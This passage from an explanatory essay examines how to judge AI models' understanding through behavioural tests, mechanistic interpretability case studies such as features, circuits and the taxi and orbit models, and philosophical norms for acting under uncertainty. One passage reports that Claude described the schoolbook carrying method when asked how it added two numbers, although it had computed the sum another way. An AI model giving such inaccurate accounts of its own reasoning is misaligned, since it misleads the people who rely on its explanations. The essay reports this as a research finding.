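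### Why a failure may not show a lack of understanding

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2026) warn against *anthropocentric bias*, which Queloz and Beckmann describe as applying to AI systems a conception of understanding that suits people. One form of this bias is ignoring the conditions under which a model has to answer. If it must give the period of the Moon pendulum at once, it has to divide, take a square root and multiply without writing anything down. It may then get the answer wrong only because it had too little room to work, like a student who has to do the same calculation in her head. Letting the model write out its steps can correct the error without teaching it anything new about pendulums.

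A model may also be able to state the relevant facts but fail to use them. Sehwag and colleagues found that the models' predictions of experiments improved by about 3 percentage points on average when experts supplied background facts. When the researchers then removed every fact that a model could already state correctly when asked, nearly all the models did worse, so they had evidently not used those facts as well when the question didn't include them.

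The content of a question can interfere with a test of reasoning. Queloz and Beckmann cite research in which models were more willing to accept a valid argument when it concluded that apples are fruits than when it concluded that some apples are institutions. People make the same kind of mistake. A model that rejects the argument about institutions may still be able to follow its logic, so a fair test of logic would use made-up words that nobody has opinions about. They also describe a case in which researchers found an accurate map inside a model trained on taxi routes, even though the model's mistakes had seemed to show that it had none.

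Excuses like these could explain away any failed test, so whoever offers one should have to show that it is true. If a model's supporters say that it had no room to work through the problem, the judge can give it room and ask a similar question. If they say that it misread the question, she can reword it, or leave something unclear and see whether the model asks for clarification. If the model still fails, she can rule out that excuse.

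Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gets pendulum questions right when it writes out its steps and wrong when it doesn't. She has learned something about the scope of its understanding. She can reasonably say that it understands pendulums, but she shouldn't use it where it has to answer at once. When she is deciding whether to use an agent for a job, a failure under the conditions of that job counts against the agent, whatever caused it.

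### Why a success may not show understanding

A schoolboy who adds whenever he sees "more" and subtracts whenever he sees "less" can answer many pages of exercises correctly. But if he is told that Ben has 8 marbles, 3 more than Ana, and asked how many Ana has, he answers 11 instead of 5.

Models can use cues that are harder to spot. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to decide whether film reviews were favourable. The model did this reliably, but it had learned to rely on actors' names, because some names went with favourable reviews in the training data and others with unfavourable ones. When the researchers replaced one actor's name with another and left the rest of the review unchanged, the model's classification often changed. Testing it on more reviews of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the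 names would still have helped it classify them correctly.

The schoolboy's shortcut and the model's both worked because the examples shared a feature unrelated to the subject. A high score therefore shows that an agent can handle questions similar to those in the test. To find out which similarities matter for this agent, the judge has to choose deliberately how her questions differ.

### Choosing the questions

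New cases are the best protection against memorised answers. SciPredict used results published after a fixed date for this reason, whereas WhatIfBench draws on public websites, where models may have read discussions of the same questions. New cases are easy to make for a subject that has a theory. With a hundred values each for length, weight, gravity and angle, we can describe 100 million pendulums, and no agent is likely to have memorised the answers for all of them.

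The judge should then change details that don't affect the correct answer, such as the wording of the question, the names of the people in it or the order of the facts, and check that the agent's answer stays the same. The most useful changes are to details that seem relevant. Most people expect a heavier pendulum to swing at a different rate, so doubling its weight is a better test than changing its color.

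Irrelevant changes are not enough, because an agent that always answered "2.01 seconds" would pass. She also needs changes that affect the time, and the agent should adjust its answer in the right direction and by about the right amount. It helps if some of these changes look irrelevant, such as releasing the pendulum from 60 degrees. She can present a wide swing and a heavier weight together and ask which affects the time.

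Finally, she should test several abilities on the same topic, because it is risky to assume that an AI system with one ability has the others. She can ask it to calculate a pendulum's period, explain why a longer pendulum swings more slowly, and find the mistake in a solution that applies the small-angle formula to a wide swing. She can also set a practical task, such as building a pendulum with a period of one second, which needs a string about 24.8 centimetres long.

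Finally, she compares the results. Suppose an agent has correctly explained that the weight makes no difference, and she then gives it a clock that runs fast. It should lengthen the pendulum. If it instead hangs a heavier weight in the same place, its explanation doesn't guide its actions, even if it would have answered every written question correctly.

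## Examining what goes on inside a model

When an agent explains pendulums correctly but adjusts a pendulum clock wrongly, a judge can see that its explanation didn't guide its action, but she can't see what did. If the agent is a person, she can only ask more questions. If it is a neural network, researchers can record every number it computes, change some of them and run it again. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that identifies the internal parts of a neural network that produce its outputs. The numbers are easy to record but hard to interpret, because there are so many and nobody has labelled them.

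### Features, connections and circuits

A language model turns each word or part of a word in its input into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the lists and adds them to the lists, and the model produces its next word from the result. Researchers have found that a model often represents a concept as a particular direction, called a *feature*, in the space of these numbers.

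As a simplified example with lists of two numbers, suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. We measure how strongly the list (3, 4) represents the bridge by multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the direction and adding the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The list (4, −3) gives 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so it doesn't represent the bridge.

In 2024, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how the researchers checked it. The feature responded to the bridge in several languages, in roundabout descriptions and in images, so it didn't depend on particular wording. Its strongest responses were only to this bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

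These checks show only a correlation, like the one between a falling barometer and a storm. To find out whether a feature affects the output, researchers use *steering*, which means raising or lowering the feature's strength while the model runs. In the small example, adding ten times the bridge direction to (3, 4) gives (9, 12) and raises the strength from 5 to 15. When the researchers held Claude's bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

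The answer was absurd, but Beckmann and Queloz think such errors support comparing features with human concepts. A person who has a concept can misapply it, whereas a signal that merely correlates with the bridge can't be mistaken. They cite an argument that training gives features a function, because it keeps the internal states that help the model predict text. On that view, a bridge feature that becomes active for something else is in error, like a smoke alarm set off by steam.

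Researchers also look for *connections*, through which one feature strengthens or weakens another. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball", its features for Jordan strengthen a feature for basketball. A *circuit* is a group of components, usually spread over several layers, that together carry out a procedure such as addition. Unlike a stored fact about one sum, a circuit can give the right answer to a different sum that the model has never seen.

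### A diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Preeclampsia is a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, handled a probable case. They described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. They asked Claude which one other symptom the doctor should ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, though the researchers hadn't mentioned the condition in their question.

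A doctor would reach these answers by recognising the disease and recalling its other signs. Nobody could tell from the answers alone whether Claude did the same or relied on word association, which could also have produced them if texts about pregnant women with headaches often go on to mention blurred vision.

The researchers therefore traced how the features affected one another. They trained a second network to imitate Claude's computation using units that mostly stand for one thing each, with only a few active at a time. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one and drew the result as an *attribution graph*. The complete graph had millions of links, so they kept only those that contributed most to the model's output.

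Queloz and Beckmann report that the main links from the words of the question to "visual disturbances" ran through features for preeclampsia, which strengthened features for its other signs. If Claude had relied on word association, the main links would have run directly from the question to "visual disturbances". Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, were also active.

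Next, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features. Claude's top suggestion changed to a question about decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis. This is much better evidence than a garbled answer would have been, because almost any damage to a network can garble its output, but random damage would rarely produce the right question for the next most likely disease.

Even so, the experiment used only one description of one patient. It gives a doctor some reason to trust Claude with similar cases of preeclampsia, but no reason to trust it with pneumonia, because diagnosing pneumonia would depend on different connections inside the model.

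### How models add

A general circuit would justify wider trust, and researchers found an early example in a small network they had trained on *modular addition*, in which numbers start again after reaching a fixed limit, as the hours do on a clock. At first the network failed on new sums, so it seemed to have only memorised its examples. Then a researcher left the training running while on holiday. When the researcher returned, the network could do new sums and had become simpler inside.

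In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method a neural network had learned for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a clock face, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network doesn't have to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle.

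Turning the angle back into a number is harder. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 99, so that neighbours are 3.6 degrees apart. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its distance from the angle it computed. The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a very small error could make the network pick the wrong number. On a circle that turns ten times as fast, neighbours are 36 degrees apart and score only 0.81, but a number ten places away lands on the same spot as the right answer and also scores 1. If the network adds the scores from both circles, the right answer gets 2 and no other number gets more than 1.81. Nanda's network combined several circles in this way.

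Larger models also use circles. In 2026, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found a group of just 28 neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that adds ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. If someone asks which month comes eight months after June, the model treats June as 6, adds 8 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. The researchers had expected it to use a circle with twelve positions for months. This is a good example of what Kitcher meant by unification, since the same pattern produces answers to questions that look different.

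Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers in yet another way. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. The estimate can be rough, because anything between 90 and 100 leads to the same answer.

Claude had used a different method, but when someone asked how it had reached 95, it described the one children learn at school, in which we add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

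The difference matters for predicting the model's mistakes. If the model's estimate for 36 + 59 were 88, it would answer 85, the same answer a pupil would get by forgetting to carry the 1. But a bad estimate could just as easily make it answer 76 or 96 instead of 86 for 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. A teacher who believed the model's own account would expect it to get sums like that right, and would decide that it needed practice in carrying.

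### Whether a taxi model had a map

Researchers have looked inside models to question what a failure shows, as well as to explain a success. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey was an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as north or south-east. The models never saw a map. One learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers slightly altered the street lengths, and a third from random wandering.

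All three models nearly always predicted a legal next turn. The model trained on the shortest routes also found the shortest way between new pairs of places 97 per cent of the time. But a program can often make legal moves without keeping track of where it is. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold a thousand, a program that chooses columns at random, without looking at the board, will choose a legal one in more than 99 per cent of positions.

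Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer stretches of a journey. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination also have the same legal continuations. A model's *compression* score measures how consistently it treats two such routes alike, with 1 being perfect. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

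Finally, the researchers drew the map that the models' routes implied. Even for the model trained on random journeys, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors didn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers mislabelled turns in correct routes as often as the model made errors, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the city's street map.

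Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the map inside the models by trying to work out from a model's internal numbers which intersection the taxi had reached. The last column of the table gives the share of intersections they identified correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. The other figures come from the 2024 tests.

| Journeys the model learned from | Legal next turns | Compression | Legal journeys with forced detours at 10% of turns | Intersections that researchers could read |
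|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random journeys | about 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The model trained on random journeys also used the position information that the researchers had read from it. Suppose the taxi is one block west of its destination, so it should go east. The researchers replaced the feature for its position with the feature for an intersection one block south of the destination, from which it should go north. In 93 per cent of 200 such cases, the model chose the move that suited the false position. It made that move in only 8 per cent of cases when the researchers substituted features for random intersections, and never when they left the features unchanged.

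The researchers also found streets represented in the model. When they gave the model an intersection's feature and a move, the feature that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 77 per cent of the streets they tested. A separate feature, which they call a "goal compass", represented the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but could rarely find its way to distant places.

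The model has a good map but still goes wrong, which Beckmann and colleagues blame on the way it stores the intersections. There are about 4,500 intersections and the model's lists have only 1,600 entries, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. They overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. The angle between one intersection's direction and the nearest other one is about 48 degrees on average, and the cosine of 48 degrees is about 0.67. If the model marks the taxi's true position with a strength of 300, the other intersection therefore gets a reading of about 200. Stray signals that add 60 to that reading bring it to only 260, so they do no harm. But if the model marks the true position with a strength of only 150, the other intersection gets 100, and the same stray signals raise it to 160. The model then chooses its next turn as if the taxi were at the other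 intersection.

Many of these mix-ups are harmless, because the model tends to assign similar directions to intersections with the same legal turns. If a taxi can go only north or east from either of two intersections, the model can confuse them and still make a legal move. It can then recover the taxi's true position from its record of recent positions. The worst errors happened when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. This hardly ever happened in training, but forced detours cause it.

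Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes of the kind used in the compression test. The model correctly located the taxi at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. So a low compression score doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the intersection.

This is good evidence that one of the three models had a map, but it doesn't fully explain that model's failures. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct position, the share of journeys the model completed despite detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent. The reanalysis also supports Vafa's conclusion about the two models that had learned from shortest routes, since the researchers found little of the map in them.

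The two groups also mean different things by recovering a map. Under Vafa's definition, a model has recovered the map only if it can produce every legal route and no others. The model trained on random journeys still fails that test, whatever researchers find inside it. A passenger would probably prefer this definition, because a model that fails it may send the car the wrong way down a street.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

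Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, but Newton's law of gravity explained why they are ellipses and applied to many other things. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained it on ten million simulated sequences, and it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't seen.

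The researchers tested whether the model relied on Newton's law by training it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that already relied on the law should learn this easily from a few examples, but this model's predictions were poor. They did not look for the law inside the model because the internal workings of large models are hard to interpret and may not show how a model will behave with new data.

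The researchers then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They applied it to the model's forces in five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)),

where *m*₁ is one of the two masses. Newton's force weakens with distance, but this formula doesn't contain the distance at all. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time. The procedure could therefore find the law when a model used it.

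*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that this model had a more basic problem than failing to use a law it had learned, as the taxi case might suggest. Its representation of position was inaccurate. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own list of numbers, which were random at first. The model had to learn from examples that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate representation of position, it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance. In this case, looking inside the model supported the conclusion of the behavioural test.

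Liu and colleagues then trained new models on exact coordinates, with small errors added to the data so that the models would learn to cope with their own mistakes. If a model could see a long stretch of an orbit, it fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. If it could see only the last few positions, it represented forces, as Newton did. Newton's laws explain why so few positions are enough. Over a short time Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

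*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²,

where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that knows how gravity depends on position needs only the last two positions to work out the next one, but it can't fit an ellipse to two points.

The researchers knew that the recent past is enough to predict an orbit, and they restricted these models accordingly, so we shouldn't conclude that the models discovered Newton's law unaided. A scientist studying something that nobody understands wouldn't know which restriction to impose.

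### Accounts of understanding built on this evidence

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding in language models. A model has *conceptual understanding* if it has features that bring together different descriptions of the same thing, such as the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. *State-of-the-world understanding* requires connections between features that represent facts, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball, and the ability to keep track of changes. A model has *principled understanding* if a circuit carries out a general rule that covers many facts, as with addition. They stress that a model with such a circuit usually also uses cruder methods, so it can have principled understanding of a subject and still answer some questions by rote.

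Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that neural networks often understand things in a fractured way. He says an agent has *systematic understanding* of a property of a system if it contains an adequate internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the system, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if we can describe it more briefly than by listing the data, and if the description predicts the data well. A network that has only memorised its examples hasn't compressed them, so on this account it understands nothing.

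Freeborn thinks networks fall short of the scientific ideal because their internal variables often don't match the natural ones and their knowledge comes in pieces that each work only locally. Many networks compute a function made up of flat pieces joined at the edges. Suppose a network has learned the periods of pendulums between one and four metres long and uses a single straight line for all of them. The line is never more than 6 per cent out within that range, but for a nine-metre pendulum it gives 7.4 seconds instead of the correct 6.0. A real network would use many short lines and be much more accurate up to four metres, but beyond that it would still continue in a straight line. The five formulas from the orbit test also fit Freeborn's description.

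Freeborn doesn't apply his account directly to language models. He thinks we should first ask whether they understand language, and only then whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

Queloz and Beckmann published the most detailed account in September 2026. They point out that a language model's understanding of a subject does not reside in a single place. Many mechanisms of varying quality work side by side, and they may help, replace or overrule one another. Queloz and Beckmann therefore define understanding by where the output comes from. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case, they say, if the case correctly activates *sound circuitry* and that circuitry controls the output.

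Circuitry is sound to the extent that its internal states match the parts of the subject that matter for the task and how those parts depend on one another. The match must not be accidental, and it must be close enough that the circuitry would reliably give correct answers if the rest of the model didn't override it. A model understands a whole subject, with respect to some task and within some scope, to the extent that its outputs within that scope come from sound circuitry, though not necessarily the same circuitry each time.

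A model can fail each of these conditions separately. The orbit model seems to have had no sound circuitry for gravity. The taxi model's circuitry was sound and active, but the model applied it to the wrong intersection. Unreliable mechanisms can also outweigh sound circuitry that is active, which is why some models make mistakes when matching opening and closing brackets. When researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms in these models, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

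Queloz and Beckmann use these conditions to distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its *hold*, which is how reliably that circuitry comes into use and controls what the model does. The distinction also applies to people. On a test in which half the questions are about narrow pendulum swings and half about wide ones, two students might each score 50 per cent. One knows only the simple formula but always applies it correctly, so she gets all the narrow swings right and all the wide ones wrong. The other also knows the correction for wide swings, but gets flustered and answers half the questions of each kind wrong. The first has a shallow understanding with a firm hold and needs to learn the correction, while the second has a deeper understanding with a weak hold and needs practice.

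Some evidence suggests that developers can improve a model's hold without adding much depth. In 2026, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues compared a model trained to reason step by step with the basic model it came from. The basic model could already make the individual moves, such as planning, checking and going back. Adding a simple program that chose the next move closed most of the gap between the two models.

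The definition doesn't count lucky answers as understanding, such as when a model classifies a film review correctly because of an actor's name. But somebody has to decide which circuitry is sound, and this requires knowing how the subject works. The decision is easy for addition and possible for preeclampsia. If a model diagnosed a disease that no doctor could explain, researchers might find the circuitry but be unable to tell whether it matched the disease. They would then have to check the model's predictions about patients, as they would with any new theory.

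### Two mistakes in interpreting circuits

Queloz and Beckmann describe two mistakes that researchers can make even after examining a model correctly. One is the *localisation fallacy*, in which researchers find a sound circuit for a task, see that it is inactive in some other cases, and conclude that the model doesn't understand what it is doing in those cases. That conclusion would follow only if the model had no other way to do the task properly.

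A model often has more than one way to do the same task. GPT-2, for example, completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If researchers disable one of the components that copy the name, others in later layers take over. In 2026, Xi Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could do a given task without the rest of the network, each time making the search less likely to reuse connections. They found several circuits with little overlap, each of which could do the task on its own.

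If the circuit is inactive in these cases, a judge loses her reason for thinking that the model understands them, though it still may. Her evidence that the model was reliable came from that circuit.

The other mistake is the *heuristic exclusion fallacy*, in which researchers discover that a crude shortcut contributed to an answer and conclude that the model doesn't understand the task. Claude's addition of 36 and 59 shows why this doesn't follow. One pathway uses only the last digits, which leaves every number ending in 5 as a possible answer. Another estimates the sum at about 92, which leaves several nearby numbers. Combining the two gives exactly 95, which neither pathway could find alone.

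The schoolboy who adds whenever he sees "more" is different, because nothing else in his method corrects the shortcut when it fails. So someone who learns that a model uses a shortcut should check its answers in cases where the shortcut alone would give the wrong one. If the model gets those right too, something else in it is correcting the shortcut.

### What researchers can't yet see

The methods are approximate. An attribution graph describes a network that the researchers trained to imitate the model. The graph includes unexplained "error" terms for whatever that network fails to reproduce. "The preeclampsia feature" is also a simplification, because the researchers grouped several features with roughly the same role. Anthropic says its method reveals only part of what happens inside Claude.

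Most of the evidence also comes from single questions or from small or old models. The taxi model had to learn a city with a fixed number of intersections, where each legal turn always leads to the same place. Medicine is far less orderly, and Beckmann and colleagues leave open what a model would need in more complex settings. Beckmann and Queloz also took part in the reanalysis of the taxi model and then used it to support their own definition, which raises a question about independence. They have published the code, so others can check the result.

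Queloz and Beckmann admit that the leading models of 2026 are too complex for researchers to reconstruct in full. They treat the results from smaller models as proof that networks of this type can form general procedures, and they argue that larger ones should be at least as capable of doing so. One reason is that a larger network has room to develop circuits for rare tasks, while a smaller one uses its limited capacity for common tasks. They don't claim that this shows what any particular model does.

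They also think a full reconstruction is often unnecessary. A hospital that wants to use a model to interpret blood tests doesn't need to know how it writes poetry. The system cards that AI companies publish with new models increasingly include some relevant evidence, such as features the companies have identified and the effects of changing them. This evidence is useful, but the company decides which findings to publish. A hospital should ask whether anyone has examined how the model does the task the hospital has in mind, and on how many cases.

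### Whether the mechanism matters

Barman, de Regt and their co-authors hold that we should judge understanding by performance. On their view, it doesn't matter whether a model adds with circles, estimates or the school method, as long as it answers a wide enough range of questions correctly.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that past successes can't settle whether a model will succeed in a new case, because success depends on what inside the model stays the same from one case to the next. Two models can do equally well on a thousand film reviews while one relies on the reviewer's opinion and the other on the actors' names. Someone who looks inside a model can learn which it relies on before it has to process a review with an unfamiliar cast.

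A defender of the behavioural conception could answer that swapping the names would have revealed the same thing. Behavioural tests are often enough to reveal such failures. For example, all three taxi models predicted legal turns almost perfectly, but the forced detours separated the best from the other two without anyone looking inside them. A judge who can test a model thoroughly under the conditions of the job will usually learn more from those tests than from an incomplete picture of its circuits.

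But she first has to think of swapping the names. Researchers who find that a model relies on names know to run that test, and if they find a circuit, they know which part of the model to disturb. Looking inside also helps explain failures. A taxi firm choosing among the three models needs only the detour test, but an engineer repairing the one it buys must find out whether the model is missing some streets or has lost track of the taxi's position.

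## Setting how much understanding an action requires

A judge who knows how well an agent understands something must still decide whether the agent understands it well enough to act. Philosophers have debated a similar question about knowledge. They are looking for a *norm for action*, a rule for how good an agent's grounds must be before it may act on a claim.

### Whether people may act only on what they know

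Suppose a lottery sells 10,000 tickets and pays one prize of $5,000, and somebody offers a ticket holder one cent for her ticket. She sells it, reasoning that the ticket will lose and that a cent is better than nothing. Her first premise is 99.99 per cent likely to be true, but the reasoning is absurd, because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. Hawthorne and Stanley say in *Knowledge and Action* that she went wrong by acting on something she didn't know.

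Their rule covers choices in which the best option depends on whether a claim is true. In such a choice, a person may treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if she knows it. People do criticise one another by this standard. For example, we blame a doctor who used a needle without knowing that it was safe, even if he felt sure it was and turned out to be right.

The obvious objection is that people often have to act without knowing. As Wolfgang Schwarz points out, we usually can't tell which option is best and can only choose one with a good chance of success and little downside. Hawthorne and Stanley consider a driver at a fork in the road who thinks the restaurant is probably on the left and has no way to check. They agree that she should turn left, but because the restaurant is more likely to be there, rather than because it is there. She can know that it is more likely, or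 that three of the five people she asked pointed that way, and either can be her reason. The difference affects what people do. Someone who knows only that rain is likely takes an umbrella on her walk, but would cancel the walk if she knew that it would rain.

This reply suits someone judging an agent, because they can know how often the agent has been right, and about what, even though they seldom know that it will be right.

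Others would require less than knowledge. In *Must we act only on what we know?*, Littlejohn (2009) argues that a person may treat something as a reason without knowing that it is true. He reports in a discussion note from the same year, *On Treating Something as a Reason for Action*, that many epistemologists want to replace the knowledge rule with one that requires only justification. The two rules differ in the case of a nurse who takes a needle from a sealed packet marked "sterile", but the needle isn't sterile because of a fault at the factory. If she needs only justification, she has done nothing wrong. Hawthorne and Stanley would say that she broke the knowledge rule but has a good excuse.

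They support the stricter rule with the story of Hannah, whose husband Mordechai goes missing in a war. After five years she reasonably concludes he is dead and remarries, and then he comes home. They think he can fairly complain that she remarried without knowing he had died, and that he wouldn't accept her justified belief as an excuse. The story doesn't seem decisive, since we can sympathise with Mordechai and still think Hannah did nothing wrong. The dispute also makes little difference to a judge, who has to decide before anyone knows how things turn out and would look at the same evidence under either rule.

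Gao (2017), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, objects that scientists properly act on theories they believe to be false but accurate enough for the purpose. Tom does this whenever he uses the ideal gas law. Hawthorne and Stanley could answer that he relies instead on the claim that the law is accurate to within one per cent for a thin gas, which is true and which he may well know. This seems right, and it explains why the technician was wrong to report a leak from a cylinder that had lost no gas. He didn't know how accurate the law was for a gas that dense.

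### Whether there is a special norm at all

Some philosophers think this debate starts from a mistake. Simion (2018), in *No Epistemic Norm for Action*, points out that a rule about speed needn't be a traffic rule. If a man's sister gets carsick above 30 kilometres an hour, he should drive at 30 for moral reasons, even though the law allows 50. Likewise, "Don't jump in the lake unless you know how to swim" mentions knowledge, but its purpose is to keep people alive. In Simion's view, a norm is epistemic only if it serves an epistemic aim, such as gaining or sharing knowledge. Assertion has such an aim, but buying chocolate doesn't, so how much someone must know before buying chocolate is a practical or moral matter.

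Fassio reaches a similar conclusion about practical reasoning in *Is there an epistemic norm of practical reasoning?*. He holds that we ought to reason from facts that bear on what to do. Knowing the facts is a reliable way to follow this norm, so when we criticise someone for not knowing, we are criticising how she tried to follow it. He compares this to criticising someone who made no effort to keep a promise, which is fair even if she happened to keep it. He adds that our standards become very demanding when following the norm matters a great deal.

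A judge can accept either view and still ask how much an agent has to know. Both views also help show why the answer varies. Means that are good enough for one purpose may be too risky for another.

Even if the knowledge rule is correct, it covers only what may count as a reason, not which reasons are enough to act on. In an example from Jessica Brown, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient already under anaesthetic, she stops to read the notes. A nurse explains that the surgeon knows which kidney it is but shouldn't operate before checking. If the nurse is right, the surgeon may treat the fact that the left kidney is diseased as a reason to remove it, but that reason is not enough for her to start cutting before she checks.

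Hawthorne and Stanley can't easily say this, because their version of decision theory gives whatever a person knows a probability of 1, so a surgeon gains nothing by checking what she already knows. But their rule doesn't need that theory. *Two Ways to Put Knowledge First* separates the rule from the claim that what a person knows determines what it is rational for her to do, and recommends keeping only the rule.

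These rules are about single claims, whereas understanding covers many claims and their connections. We can still apply the rules to understanding by asking which claims an action depends on. Keeping cans out of a bonfire depends on only one claim, which Anna knows. Someone who writes the disposal rules for a recycling yard has to choose between venting the cans, cooling them and keeping them apart, and each choice depends on what would happen if the workers did something else. She can't choose for good reasons unless she can answer those counterfactual questions. An action therefore requires more understanding when it depends on the answers to more such questions, and that understanding needs to be more secure when a wrong answer would do more harm.

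### How the stakes enter

A couple could pay in a cheque on Friday, when the bank is crowded, or come back on Saturday, because they remember the bank being open on a Saturday. If nothing depends on the cheque, they can reasonably go home. If they will lose their house unless the money arrives before Monday, they should stay or ask someone whether the bank will be open, even though their memory is equally good in both cases.

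Hawthorne and Stanley suggest that the couple may know in the first case that the bank will open on Saturday and not know it in the second, because a person can lose knowledge when more is at stake. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a similar view in their book *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*. They hold that what a person knows is well enough supported to justify her in doing anything at all. The couple with the house at risk can't justify going home, so on this principle they don't know that the bank will open on Saturday.

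Alternatively, the couple know just as much in both cases but need to know more in the second. This way of talking is more practical for someone who has to report on an agent. If "knows" or "understands" changed with the stakes, a hospital and a school could receive opposite reports on the same model from the same evidence. A judge who separates how much an agent understands from how much an action requires can give everyone the same report and let each of them set a threshold.

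Scientists who test hypotheses have the same problem. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they can't avoid it, because they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that people who build a system to classify patients as having a disease or not are trying to minimise the inductive risk of its intended uses. A system built to screen healthy people may therefore be unsuitable for deciding who has an operation, even if it is equally accurate in both uses.

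The calculation is simple. Suppose a right action gains *g*, a wrong one costs *c*, and doing nothing gains and costs nothing. An agent that is right with probability *p* gains on average

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is greater than zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). If a mistake costs as much as a success gains, the agent should act whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a mistake costs ten times as much, it needs to be right more than 91 per cent of the time, and if a mistake costs a hundred times as much, more than 99 per cent.

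Doing nothing can also cause harm, as when a patient is bleeding. If that harm is *a*, the threshold falls to (*c* − *a*)/(*g* + *c*). With a gain (*g*) of 1, a harm from mistakes (*c*) of 10 and a harm from doing nothing (*a*) of 3, the threshold falls from 91 per cent to 64 per cent. We therefore rightly accept a bystander's first aid in an emergency but would refuse it in a waiting room, even though the bystander understands the same amount in both places.

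### Medicines that nobody could explain

The calculation includes only how often the agent is right. If that is all that matters, a judge can count the agent's successes without asking whether it understands.

The philosopher Alex John London defended something close to this for medicine in 2019. Doctors gave people aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years although the mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to, because they had seen the drugs help. London quotes Aristotle's remark that people with experience but no theory often do better than those who have only theory.

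Plausible explanations, on the other hand, have led doctors to do harm. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more people were getting cancer and dying with the supplements than without them. London doesn't reject explanation everywhere. We should expect engineers to explain why a bridge will stand, because they know the causes well. In medicine, where people understand the causes poorly, he thinks a careful test is worth more than a theory, and that preferring a simple but less accurate model puts patients at risk needlessly.

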